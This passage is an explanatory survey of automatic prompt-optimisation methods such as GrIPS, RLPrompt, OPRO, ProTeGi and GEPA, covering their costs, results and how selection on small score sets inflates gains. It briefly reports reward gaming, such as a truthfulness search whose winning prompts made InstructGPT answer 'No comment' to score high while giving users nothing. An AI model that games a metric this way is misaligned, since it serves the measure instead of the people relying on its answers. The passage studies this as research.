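Some of the edits that raised accuracy were sensible simplifications. In a task about spotting errors in questions, the winning instruction for curie replaced "free of any grammatical or logical errors" with "free of errors". Other edits left an instruction that no longer described the task. For a task that asked the model to classify tweets as positive or negative, the winning instruction for GPT-2 XL was "In this task, you are given a text from tweets . There."

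This text no longer contains a request and does not mention the two labels. GPT-2 XL could still answer because the researchers' program chose whichever label was more probable as the next word.

Most of the instructions the search selected were shorter than the originals. When Prasad and colleagues disabled one type of edit at a time, GPT-2 XL's accuracy fell most without deletion, by 2.6 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 points for the other types.

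### Training a small network to write the prompt

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, train a small network to write a prompt from scratch instead of editing an instruction. Their method, RLPrompt, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward.

RLPrompt generates prompts with distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million weights. Deng and colleagues freeze these weights, insert a small network with 3.1 million weights, and train only that network. The combined model generates prompts of two or five tokens, one token at a time. The target model then answers the training examples with each prompt, and RLPrompt computes a reward from the answers. It adjusts the small network's weights to make prompts with high rewards more likely. After training, the user keeps the best prompt and discards the model that generated it.

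The gradients come only from the writer, so the target model can stay closed. But for classification, the reward depends on the target model's probabilities for the labels, which some services don't provide. RLPrompt subtracts the highest probability of any wrong label from the probability of the right one, then multiplies the difference by 200 if the answer is right and by 180 if it is wrong. With two labels, a probability of 0.6 for the right one gives a reward of (0.6 − 0.4) × 200 = 40, and a probability of 0.45 gives (0.45 − 0.55) × 180 = −18. Deng and colleagues didn't reward the probability of the right label alone, because the writer might then find prompts that push the target model towards one label whatever the input. The entropy term in GrIPS addresses a similar problem.

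RLPrompt needs far more answers from the target model than GrIPS. To find a five-token prompt for a two-label task with 16 training examples per label, it tests 16 prompts on 32 examples in each of 12,000 steps, or about 6.1 million answers in total. That was practical because the target model was small and ran on the researchers' own graphics card, where training took a few hours.

The target model, RoBERTa-large, fills in missing words. Across seven classification tasks, its average accuracy was 75.8% with RLPrompt, 69.4% with GrIPS and 68.6% with handwritten prompts. The comparison between the two searches is uneven. At its usual settings, GrIPS would need only about 1,600 answers from the model on a two-label task with 32 examples. RoBERTa-large was also not trained to follow instructions, so editing an instruction may have had less effect on it.

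### Gibberish prompts and the cost of fluency

Many of the best prompts that RLPrompt found were gibberish. Deng and colleagues studied this in a task where GPT-2 XL had to rewrite negative Yelp reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. One winning prompt was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

To find out how much requiring readable prompts would lower performance, they repeated the search but let the writer choose each token only from the 20 that a GPT-2 model ranked most likely to come next. They rated each rewritten sentence on whether it kept the original content, had the right sentiment and was grammatical, then multiplied the three ratings. The table shows the average result out of 100 for three sets of each kind of prompt.

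| Kind of prompt | Scores of the three sets |
|---|---|
| Gibberish, found by search | 62.8, 58.9, 62.6 |
| Fluent, found by search | 47.4, 46.0, 46.7 |
| Written by people | 62.3, 50.5, 47.4 |

Requiring fluency lowered scores by about 15 points on average. The best handwritten prompt was readable and scored as well as the gibberish, so effective readable prompts exist, but the restricted search didn't find them.

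The five-token limit is a likely reason for the 15-point loss from requiring fluency. The best handwritten prompt introduces the text and then a more positive or negative rewrite, which takes far more than five tokens. The fluent prompts from the search were fragments such as "I love my life (", which convey a mood but contain no instruction to rewrite. They produced the right sentiment about as reliably as the gibberish prompts, but scored about 20 points lower on keeping the original content. A longer fluent prompt might avoid the loss.

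Several of the winning gibberish prompts contain words such as "compare", "contrasts" and "difference", which have some connection with rewriting a text to say the opposite. Prompts of five randomly chosen tokens scored only 34.7. In film-review classification, placing the single ordinary word "Absolutely" before the blank that RoBERTa-large had to fill gave 91.7% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for the handwritten "It was". Deng and colleagues also found that some gibberish prompts kept much of their effect on other models.

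### What small edits can and cannot reach

GrIPS can shorten, rearrange and rephrase an instruction, but it cannot add a fact that the instruction lacks. Prasad and colleagues tested how much the starting text matters by giving GrIPS a generic instruction that listed the possible answers without describing the task. The search raised curie's accuracy from 53.8% to 56.0%, still below the 57.3% that curie reached with an unedited description of the task. The result for babbage was similar. Before any search, GPT-2 XL, which was not trained to follow instructions, did better with the generic text than with the description.

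A search that makes small edits can also get stuck on a prompt that any single edit would make worse, even though a very different prompt would be better. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) studied this problem in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, using a search that only deletes tokens. On arithmetic word problems, the search shortened a standard request for step-by-step reasoning to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 81.5% to 86.7%.

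The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and prompts made of solved examples. The program goes through the prompt from left to right and removes a token if the score stays at or above about 96% of the best so far. Accepting slightly worse prompts lets it continue past some points where no single removal would improve the score. On average, it removed 60% of the text and raised accuracy on six classification tasks from 69.6% to 74.8%. RLPrompt reached 67.5% on the same tasks.

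A stricter program, which made the single most helpful deletion at each step, found no more improvements after removing only 9% of the text. It still averaged 75.3%, so stopping early did not hurt its average. Wang and colleagues got the best result, 77.5%, with PromptQuine, which maintains many shortened prompts at once and deletes a few random tokens from copies of the better ones.

The starting template mattered even for PromptQuine. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Wang and colleagues started the search from three templates that differed only slightly in wording and layout. After the search, accuracy still ranged from 60.8% to 75.1%. If the search had found the best possible prompt each time, such small differences should have mattered much less.

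RLPrompt can use any token, so it isn't tied to a starting text, but its prompts are very short. Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, tried it on four difficult tasks, including questions about financial tables. RLPrompt's tokens alone scored at or near zero, because these tasks need detailed instructions. The researchers therefore added the tokens to a full handwritten prompt, but this scored on average 42% lower than the handwritten prompt alone. They had cut RLPrompt's budget to save computing time, which probably explains part of the loss.

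Their own method combines the GrIPS edits with several others and can apply them to words, phrases or sentences. On average, it made 35 edits to a prompt before a final round of adjustments. The final prompts raised the average score across the four tasks by 29 points for Llama 3 8B and 13 for Llama 3.2 3B, but did not raise it for Gemma 2 9B, which had the highest starting scores. GrIPS also produced smaller gains on better models. Part of the large gain for Llama 3 8B may come from fixing the format of its answers, since it began at 39% on a two-label task where guessing would give about 50%.

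### Use in 2025 and 2026

GrIPS is now mostly a historical reference. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) lists it among earlier attempts, and *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) compares only methods in which a language model writes the candidates.

Researchers still edit prompts piece by piece. Hazman and colleagues note that SPRIG applies the same edits to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. *DiffuMask* (2026) uses the deletion search of Wang and colleagues to shorten the solved examples in prompts for maths problems. In *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025), a language model marks the words that seem responsible for wrong answers, then rewrites only those. Because it writes new text, it can add information that GrIPS could not. *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2026) uses this method as a baseline, alongside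 one that changes a single token at a time but needs gradients.

RLPrompt remains a common baseline, though its results are hard to reproduce. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) ran RLPrompt and got scores well below those another team had published, and it used the published figures in its main comparison. Later methods still use rewards to train a model that writes prompts, but without the gibberish RLPrompt produced. *p1* (2026) treats prompt search as reinforcement learning and cites Deng and colleagues for the approach. *RLPE* (2026) trains a model to write a prompt after reading records of the target model's attempts at the task, which show the mistakes the prompt has to correct, whereas RLPrompt's writer received only a reward.

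## Searching with a language model that writes the candidates

A language model can add the facts that GrIPS could not, because it can write the whole instruction from scratch. Many searches since 2022 therefore use a proposer, a language model that writes the candidates. The proposer and the target can be the same model. The methods differ mainly in the proposer's input.

### Guessing the instruction from examples

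APE, short for Automatic Prompt Engineer, gives the proposer a few questions with their correct answers and prompts it for an instruction that could have led to those answers. From "cat, cats" and "box, boxes", the proposer might write "Write the plural of the word". *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) used 50 candidate instructions by default. APE tests them all on a small sample of examples, drops the weak ones and tests the rest on a fresh sample. It repeats this until only a few remain, then scores those on the whole training set.

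Scoring 50 candidates on 100 examples each would take 5,000 calls to the target model, about as many as a full GrIPS search. Dropping weak candidates early reduces this number.

Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's InstructGPT both to write the candidate instructions and to follow them. On all 24 simple language tasks, such as forming plurals and finding rhymes, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones. The average score, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human instructions. APE also matched or beat the standard human prompt on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of more difficult tests.

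The selection step matters because the proposer often writes poor candidates. On one of the harder tasks, half of InstructGPT's candidates were off-topic. The best instruction improved with diminishing returns as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 128, and it reached the human level at 64. Zhou and colleagues also tried prompting the proposer for variations on the best candidates. This raised the quality of the pool, but the top instruction tended to stay the same.

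### Showing the proposer earlier prompts

OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gives the proposer the scores of its earlier instructions, which APE does not. The proposer's input contains a list of the 20 best instructions so far, each with its score, and three example questions with answers. It ends with a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The program collects eight replies, scores them and updates the list.

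This request doesn't explain why an instruction failed, so the proposer has only the wordings and their scores. The proposer was also sensitive to the layout of its own prompt. Listing the instructions from worst to best gave better results than listing them from best to worst or in random order, possibly because text near the end of a prompt has more influence.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the target. PaLM 2-L got 34.0% right without an instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step.", a well-known handwritten prompt. The best prompt OPRO found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", scored 80.2%. On text-bison, another Google model, OPRO's best prompt scored 68.5%, compared with 65.6% for the best earlier prompt.

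These gains are slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues report whichever instruction had the highest accuracy on the test questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error is a little over one point. A gain of eight points is too large to be luck, but the gain of three points for text-bison is less certain. On a set of 23 harder reasoning tasks, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step." by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison.

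A full run requires more than 400,000 answers from the target model, because it scores eight instructions in each of 200 steps on about 260 training questions. A shorter run might do nearly as well. "Let's do the math!" appeared at step 6 and scored 78.2% on the training questions, while the best instruction appeared at step 107.

The searches also showed how sensitive PaLM 2-L is to wording. "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, and the handwritten prompt scored 71.8%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." combines the two but scored only 49.4%. A proposer that relied on the meaning of good instructions would have predicted a high score for the combination.

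In evolutionary methods such as EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, the proposer reads one or more parent prompts and writes a child by combining or altering them. The best children become the next parents. For example, the proposer might combine "Decide whether this film review is positive or negative" and "Read the text closely, then name its sentiment" into "Read this film review closely, then decide whether it is positive or negative". *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as "self-referential mutation". The phrase fits Promptbreeder best because it also evolves the instructions that tell the proposer how to change a prompt.

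### Writing a criticism before the new prompt

A proposer can try to fix the target model's mistakes if it is shown them. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) describe ProTeGi, a method that uses a language model to criticize the current prompt and then to write a new one that addresses the criticism. They call the criticisms textual gradients, by analogy with numerical gradients, although the method computes no derivatives. Other researchers have since tested how well the analogy holds.

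Suppose a bicycle shop wants a model to mark customers' messages as urgent or not. The shop counts a message as urgent only if it reports a fault that could hurt someone, but the starting instruction is just "Is this message urgent? Answer yes or no." A round of ProTeGi might go as follows.

1. The target model labels 64 messages. It answers "no" to "The front brake slips now and then. No rush, whenever you have a slot", and "yes" to "WHERE IS MY BELL??? I ordered it on Monday!" Both answers are wrong.
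2. The program puts the instruction and a few of these errors into a fixed request, which asks why the prompt could have led to them. The proposer replies: "The prompt does not define urgency, so the customer's tone may decide the answer."
3. The program sends this criticism back with the instruction and the errors, and asks for an improved prompt. The proposer writes: "Does this message report a fault that could injure the rider? Answer yes or no."
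4. The program asks for other wordings with the same meaning. One is "Could the fault in this message hurt someone on the bicycle? Answer yes or no."
5. The program tests the new prompts on labelled messages and carries the best ones into the next round.

Pryzant and colleagues had a language model write four criticisms for each group of four errors, one new prompt for each criticism, and two paraphrases of each new prompt. From these, the program randomly picked eight candidates per parent. It kept the best four overall as parents for the next round, as in GrIPS's optional beam search, and ran for six rounds.

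Up to 32 candidates compete in each round, and testing them all thoroughly would be costly. ProTeGi therefore uses a bandit rule, which takes its name from the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. FormatSpread's sampling serves the same purpose. At each step, ProTeGi tests the candidate p with the highest value of

Q(p) + c √( ln t / N(p) )

where Q(p) is the candidate's estimated score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has answered, t is the number of testing steps so far and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for candidates with few tests. Pryzant and colleagues set c to 2. At step 10, a prompt that scored 0.80 on 20 messages gets 0.80 + 0.68 = 1.48, while one that scored 0.70 on five messages gets 0.70 + 1.36 = 2.06. The program tests the second one next, since its score is still so uncertain.

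The tests of ProTeGi used GPT-3.5 on four detection tasks: hate speech, false political statements, sarcasm in Arabic tweets, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. Each task had 50 examples for development and 150 for testing. The measure was F1, which here balances missed cases against false alarms. On average, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3%, on a search that edits phrases by 8.2%, and on an APE-style search that only paraphrases by 3.9%.

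Part of the improvement over the starting prompts comes from reporting the highest test score among the final candidates. In 12 repetitions of the comparison with paraphrasing, run with a much smaller budget, ProTeGi's accuracy was five points higher on jailbreaks but only one or two points higher on the other tasks. The criticisms seem to help most when the task is unfamiliar and the original description is vague.

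With 25 test answers per candidate, the bandit rule raised F1 on the jailbreak task to 0.83, compared with 0.77 when the program divided its tests evenly. More rounds helped less, because scores on all four tasks peaked after about three. With 12 to 50 test answers per candidate, six rounds would take at most about 4,000 to 11,000 answers from the target model, plus the proposer's calls.

The scores reported for APE, OPRO and ProTeGi are out of date, because the methods date from 2022 and 2023 and were used on models far weaker than current ones. On GSM8K, *ESPO* (2026) found that two newer searches tied at the highest possible score. The ideas behind the older methods are still in use, particularly ProTeGi's, which newer methods have extended by showing the proposer more than the wrong answers.

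### Reflecting on the full record of an attempt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer everything that the target model wrote while working out its answer. It can also improve systems that call a model several times, for instance once to search for documents and again to answer from them, by changing one call's prompt at a time. A round with the bicycle shop's single prompt might look like this.

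1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of candidates. At the start, the pool contains only "Is this message urgent? Answer yes or no."
2. The target model answers three messages, and the program records its reasoning as well as its answers. For the slipping brake, it wrote: "The customer says there is no rush, so this can wait. No."
3. A feedback function gives each answer a score and, where possible, a comment. For the brake message, it returns a score of 0 and the comment "The correct answer is yes. The shop treats every brake fault as urgent."
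4. The proposer reads the instruction, the three records, the scores and the comments. It writes: "Answer yes if the message reports a fault that could injure the rider, such as a failing brake or a loose wheel. Ignore the customer's tone and anything they say about timing."
5. The target model answers the same three messages with the new instruction. If the average score rises, GEPA tests the instruction on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the instruction.

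ProTeGi's proposer had to guess that tone was the problem. In this example, the model's reasoning contains the mistake, and the comment supplies a rule that the shop never wrote into the prompt. The comments can come from people or from software, such as a compiler that reports why code failed. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) also shows the proposer correct answers to similar questions, so it can look for how they differ from the errors.

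GEPA also chooses parents differently. A search that always edits the best prompt can get stuck, as GrIPS did, so GEPA keeps every candidate that is best or tied for best on at least one validation example. It then removes any dominated candidate, meaning one that another candidate matches or beats on every example and beats on at least one. The "Pareto" in GEPA's full name, Genetic-Pareto, refers to this rule.

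Suppose the shop's pool contains three instructions, and the validation set has five messages. A 1 in the table marks a correct answer.

| Message | "Is this message urgent?" | "Does it report a fault that could injure the rider?" | "Does it mention the brakes?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake slips, no rush | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel wobbles, polite customer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Angry about a late bell | 0 | 1 | 1 |
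| Battery smells of burning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thanks for last week's brake repair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of becoming the next parent | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 |

GEPA drops the instruction about brakes because the one about injuries does at least as well on every message. It keeps the original, despite its lower average, because only the original handles the last two messages. A candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the number of messages on which it is the best. When the search ends, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average.

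Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks covering questions that require several documents, fact-checking, following detailed instructions, protecting private information and two kinds of mathematics. The table gives average scores. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights, and MIPROv2 is an earlier search method that selects both instructions and solved examples.

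| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used an average of 3,936 runs of the system per benchmark, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. It used most of them to check candidates against the validation set. GRPO scored higher on one benchmark, a set of competition maths problems, with 38% to GEPA's 32%.

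The choice of which prompts to edit made a large difference. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3's average score by 12.4 points. The gain was only 6.1 points when GEPA always edited the best prompt, and 5.1 points when it used a beam of four.

GEPA's prompts are much longer than OPRO's one-line instructions. One began as a single-sentence instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, with examples, on writing a query to find what the first search had missed. Much of the gain probably comes from information like this, which the starting prompt lacked.

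### How well GEPA's results hold up

The result of a GEPA search depends partly on chance. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) repeated the search with different random seeds, which changed the examples and parent prompts that the search drew. On most of the five benchmarks, the standard deviation of the test score across seeds was between 2 and 5 points. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

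The average scores in that study were also lower than those Agrawal and colleagues reported. On the questions requiring several documents, Qwen3 8B averaged 51.9%, compared with 62.3% originally, and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 58.2%, compared with 69.0%. Scores on the other two shared benchmarks were lower too. The two studies may have used different budgets or test questions, so the lower scores don't clearly show a failure to reproduce the results, but the published gains may be somewhat high.

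Two other studies from October 2026 compare GEPA with simpler alternatives. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) added a bad rule about rounding numbers to a prompt. GEPA removed the rule and gained 14.4 points. A simpler loop gained 14.5 points with the same number of evaluations. It showed a model one failure at a time and kept each rewrite that did not lower the validation score. Neither method gained anything on average when the starting prompt lacked the bad rule. The experiment tested only one model and one added fault, but it suggests that GEPA's selection method adds little when a prompt has one obvious fault.

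In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on competition maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. A prompt improved by hand scored 87.2%, which was not reliably better than the starting score. GEPA's prompt told the model to write only the final answer, in a box, after its reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that were easier to mark, an issue that also arises in disputes over how to measure prompt sensitivity. That part of the gain is useful when software has to read the answers, but it doesn't show that the model got better at maths.

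GEPA can also make prompts worse. *MAGE* (2026) reports that the model solved 34.0% of maths problems with GEPA's prompts, compared with 62.4% with the starting prompt. The proposer had only 30 training examples, and a cluster of similar failures seems to have pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy. In the same test, OPRO did no better than the starting prompt, and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0% without any search. *MAGE* introduces a competing method, so there was little incentive to tune GEPA carefully.

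### A fault that the proposer never noticed

Liu, Xia and colleagues give the clearest account of such a failure. They used GEPA's official starting prompt for GSM8K, which calls for a step-by-step solution in a fixed format with two fields, the final answer first and the working second. Because a language model generates text from left to right, it has to give its answer before it has done any of the working.

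The target model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode turned off. The proposer was Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family. The researchers compared the official prompt, a repaired version with the two fields swapped, and a minimal version that asked only for the answer. The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 test questions, including for VISTA, the method that Liu and colleagues propose instead.

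| Starting prompt | No search | After GEPA | After VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before working | 23.81% | 13.50% | 87.57% |
| Working before answer | 85.59% | 86.53% | 87.34% |
| Answer only | 20.67% | 21.68% | 85.67% |

Swapping the lines for two fields by hand raised accuracy by over 60 points. GEPA never made this swap, and its rewrites lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. Its proposer attributed the errors to the model's reasoning and added advice about it, such as how to interpret "round trip" and the need to check every sum.

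The proposer's mistake is understandable. If a model writes that the answer is 8 before justifying it, the working may well end with "2 × 3 = 8". A reader would see an arithmetic error and suggest more careful arithmetic. The cause was visible in the prompt, but nothing in the reply pointed to it. Using GPT-4o-mini as the proposer didn't help either; accuracy after the search was 23.43%.

VISTA uses one model to diagnose failures and another to rewrite the prompt. The first suggests three possible causes, each with a label, and the second rewrites the prompt once for each cause. The program tests the three rewrites on eight questions and keeps the one that improves accuracy the most. It then tests that rewrite on a validation set to decide whether to add it to the pool, as GEPA does. Occasionally it starts again from a blank prompt to avoid carrying over faults from the original.

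Most of the suggested causes come from a checklist that Liu and colleagues wrote. Its first entry describes an output format that puts the answer before the reasoning, which is the fault VISTA needed to find. Without the checklist or the fresh starts, accuracy was 22.97%. With fresh starts and three rewrites tested at once, but still no checklist, it was only 20.17%. The experiment shows that a list of known faults is very useful when the fault is on the list, but not that VISTA would find a fault nobody had thought of.

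The fall to 13.50% is also less certain than the failure to recover. Liu and colleagues ran each search with only one random seed. In the GEPA run they document, the best prompt scored 38% on 50 validation questions, up from 26% for the original. If the same prompt scored 13.50% on the test, the gap is about five standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce with 50 questions, so something else may have lowered the test score. Either way, GEPA remained more than 45 points below the repaired prompt.

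GEPA does recover from other bad starts. *ESPO* started its searches from deliberately misleading prompts, such as one that told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. Across seven tasks, GEPA raised average accuracy from 31.12% to 70.91%, and the paper's own method, also called ESPO, reached 74.67%. When the model labels cheerful tweets negative, its errors match the bad instruction, so the proposer can connect the two. The planted rounding rule was probably just as easy to trace, but the order of the fields left no such clue in the errors.

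### Why the winning prompts read well

The score still gives a prompt no credit for making sense. The winning prompts are fluent only because a language model wrote every candidate, and a model asked for a better instruction will rarely produce gibberish like RLPrompt's, even where such a prompt might score well.

Different proposer models also search different parts of the prompt space. When Yang and colleagues searched for GSM8K prompts for PaLM 2-L, the best prompt that PaLM 2-L itself proposed was "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%. GPT-4's best was a longer sentence about numerical command and clear thinking, which scored 74.5%. The task and target model were the same in both searches, so the difference in style came from the proposer.

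A fluent candidate can also describe the wrong task. In an example from Pryzant and colleagues, the model had failed to recognise a request for child grooming techniques as a jailbreak. The proposer responded with a prompt for detecting messages related to child grooming, which is a different task from detecting jailbreaks. Such a prompt could still survive if the score set contained many similar messages.

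A sensible-looking prompt can also raise the score in an unintended way. When Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that made InstructGPT's answers more truthful, some of the top-scoring instructions led the model to reply "No comment". That reply is never false, so it scored high on truthfulness, but it gave the user no information.

Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score to see how much a readable prompt could lower accuracy. They required the prompts to keep all the information needed for the task and not to contradict it. The search produced a grammatical prompt that added irrelevant trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary request for an answer in a set format. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition maths problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

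A proposer asked for a better instruction would normally leave out irrelevant remarks, so an ordinary search rarely tests whether they might help. Testing this requires asking the proposer for prompts unrelated to the task.

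## Why a found prompt scores higher

A prompt found by search may score higher because it describes the task better than the one it replaced, but it can also score higher for reasons that have little to do with the task. The table illustrates four explanations with the bicycle shop's urgent messages and gives an experiment that would support each one.

| Explanation | Example | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
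| The prompt states the task better | It explains that only dangerous faults are urgent | Repeat the search with wrong labels. The gain should disappear. |
| It fixes the format or length of the answers | It asks for a bare "yes" or "no", which the scoring program can read | Have people mark the replies to both prompts. The gain should disappear. |
| It induces a general habit | It asks for reasoning in steps | Add the same sentence to an unrelated task. Accuracy should rise there too. |
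| It won by luck | It happened to suit the messages in the score set | Test both prompts on new messages. The gain should disappear. |

*BayesPO* (2026), which uses gradients in its search, compares its prompts with ones from APE and illustrates several reasons a found prompt can score higher. On a task that asked for the second letter of a word, APE's prompt had drifted towards the second-to-last letter, and a prompt that named the right letter raised accuracy from 10% to 63%. On a task that asked whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, telling the model to type "same" raised accuracy from 8% to 34%. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of the wrong answers were probably in the wrong format. On a third task, the new prompt included a length limit that suited the six examples used in the search, and accuracy fell from 81% to 49%.

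### How much luck adds

Suppose a search compares 24 candidates, each of which would get 60% of all possible questions right, and scores each one on 100 examples. The standard error of a single score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the largest of the 24 is on average 1.95 standard errors above zero. The winner's expected score is therefore 60 + 1.95 × 4.9 = 69.5%. It looks 9.5 points better than it is, although no candidate is better than any other.

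More generally, the expected excess for equally good candidates is m times the standard error, where m depends on the number of candidates. The value of m is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 1.95 for 24 and 2.51 for 100. Going from 24 candidates to 100 adds only about three points to the expected excess, whereas keeping 24 candidates and cutting the score set from 100 examples to 25 doubles it to 19 points.

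If all 24 candidate prompts are tested on the same examples, their errors are correlated, because an easy set raises every score. Selection inflates the winning score only through the part of the error that differs between prompts. If question difficulty accounts for a share r of the variance in scores on single examples, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). When r is 0.5, an excess of 9.5 points falls to 6.7.

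Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this share in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* by running 100 combinations of prompts on the same 30 questions, for three tasks and two models. Question difficulty accounted for 19% to 91% of the variance. At 19%, 8.6 of the 9.5 points would remain, and at 91%, 2.8 would remain.

A fresh test set removes the bias from the reported score because the new questions did not affect which prompt was chosen. The score on them is as likely to be too low as too high, so the winning prompt in the example would average 60%. A single test score could still be off by about five points in either direction.

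The bias returns if researchers test several finalists and report the best score. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) reports the best test score among five finalists, as the earlier method StablePrompt did, and acknowledges that this is optimistic. With five equally good prompts and 100 test questions, reporting the best score would inflate the result by as much as 5.7 points.

### The Star Trek prompt

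A prompt that had a model do arithmetic as a starship officer may have scored higher by luck. Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-2 on GSM8K. They first tried 60 handwritten system messages combining phrases such as "You are an expert mathematician." and "This will be fun!". They then used DSPy, a prompt-search library, to have each model write its own candidates.

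The search's highest-scoring prompt came from Llama-2-70B. The prompt asked the model to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly", and the answer had to begin with "Captain's Log, Stardate". Battle and Gollapudi concluded that expressing an affinity for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

Their own figures don't support this. With the prompt, the model scored 66% on the 50 questions used in the search but only 52% on 50 others. On those others, it scored 60% with no system message and at least 56% with each of the 60 handwritten combinations. The gap between 52% and 60% is four questions, so the prompt may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

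Battle and Gollapudi ranked prompts by their average score over the two sets of questions. The Star Trek prompt averaged 59%, and the best handwritten prompt averaged 56%. But they had picked the handwritten prompt for its 68% on the evaluation questions, and it scored only 44% on the questions used in the search. Each prompt did better on the questions used to select it, so both averages include an inflated score.

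The largest searches used 100 questions and tested the winner on 100 others:

| Model | No system message, new questions | Found prompt, search questions | Found prompt, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 43% | 39% |
| Llama-2-13B | 47% | 40% | 46% |
| Llama-2-70B | 63% | 61% | 60% |

Only Mistral's score rose, by four points, which is less than one standard error. Its winning prompt was an instruction to report whether the sum of two numbers is even or odd, which has nothing to do with the questions. The task was still clear from the rest of the prompt, which contained four solved problems and a cue to reason step by step. That cue affected scores far more than any system message did. Without it, Llama-2-70B scored 18% instead of 63%.

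These models date from 2023, and a repeat with newer ones would need harder questions. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) found that five later models had an average starting accuracy of 97% on GSM8K and a similar test.

### Gains that shrink on new questions

Chen built a simple search, much like APE, to test what more elaborate methods add. With GPT-4.1 mini, the search matched GEPA's average of 61.1% over six benchmarks, using less than half as many runs of the system. GEPA was six points ahead on questions that require several documents and nearly five ahead on one set of maths problems. Most results came from single runs, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from trying many prompts and picking one, without analysing failures.

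A search that picks prompts by score can also pick one that scored well by luck. The table compares accuracy on the score set and the test set for four of the searches Chen ran. IFBench tests whether replies obey explicit constraints, and AIME is a maths competition.

| Benchmark and model | Score set | Test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 96.7% | 51.5% | 45.2 |
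| IFBench, Qwen3 8B | 88.3% | 43.9% | 44.4 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0% | 48.0% | 32.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3 8B | 66.7% | 55.3% | 11.4 |

Luck can't explain all of this. The number of model runs suggests that the IFBench search scored about 20 candidates on 30 examples each. For a search of that size, the formula gives about 17 points of luck, far less than 45, so the score set was probably also easier than the test set. For AIME, with 15 examples, the formula gives about 24 points, which is between the two drops in the table.

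The choice of examples matters as well as their number. When Chen used the first 15 of 45 AIME questions as the score set, Qwen3's winning prompt scored 46.0% on the test. When the 15 questions were drawn at random, the winning prompt scored 55.3%. A larger search budget did not reliably help. Tripling it on a set of maths problems raised score-set accuracy but lowered test accuracy. On a fact-checking task, a budget about 11 times larger raised GPT-4.1 mini's test accuracy from 45.7% to 54.7%, presumably because good prompts were harder to find.

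Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a smaller loss. Across 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the score set and 5.2 on the test set, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared on new questions.

They also counted the individual answers that changed. In a test of 49 questions about hearsay law, the new prompt corrected eight of GPT-4o mini's answers and broke nine. If each of those 17 changes were equally likely to go either way, the score would typically move by about four answers, so a gain of two or three would be little evidence that the prompt was better. On IFBench, a new prompt corrected 12 of GPT-4.1 mini's answers and broke two. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

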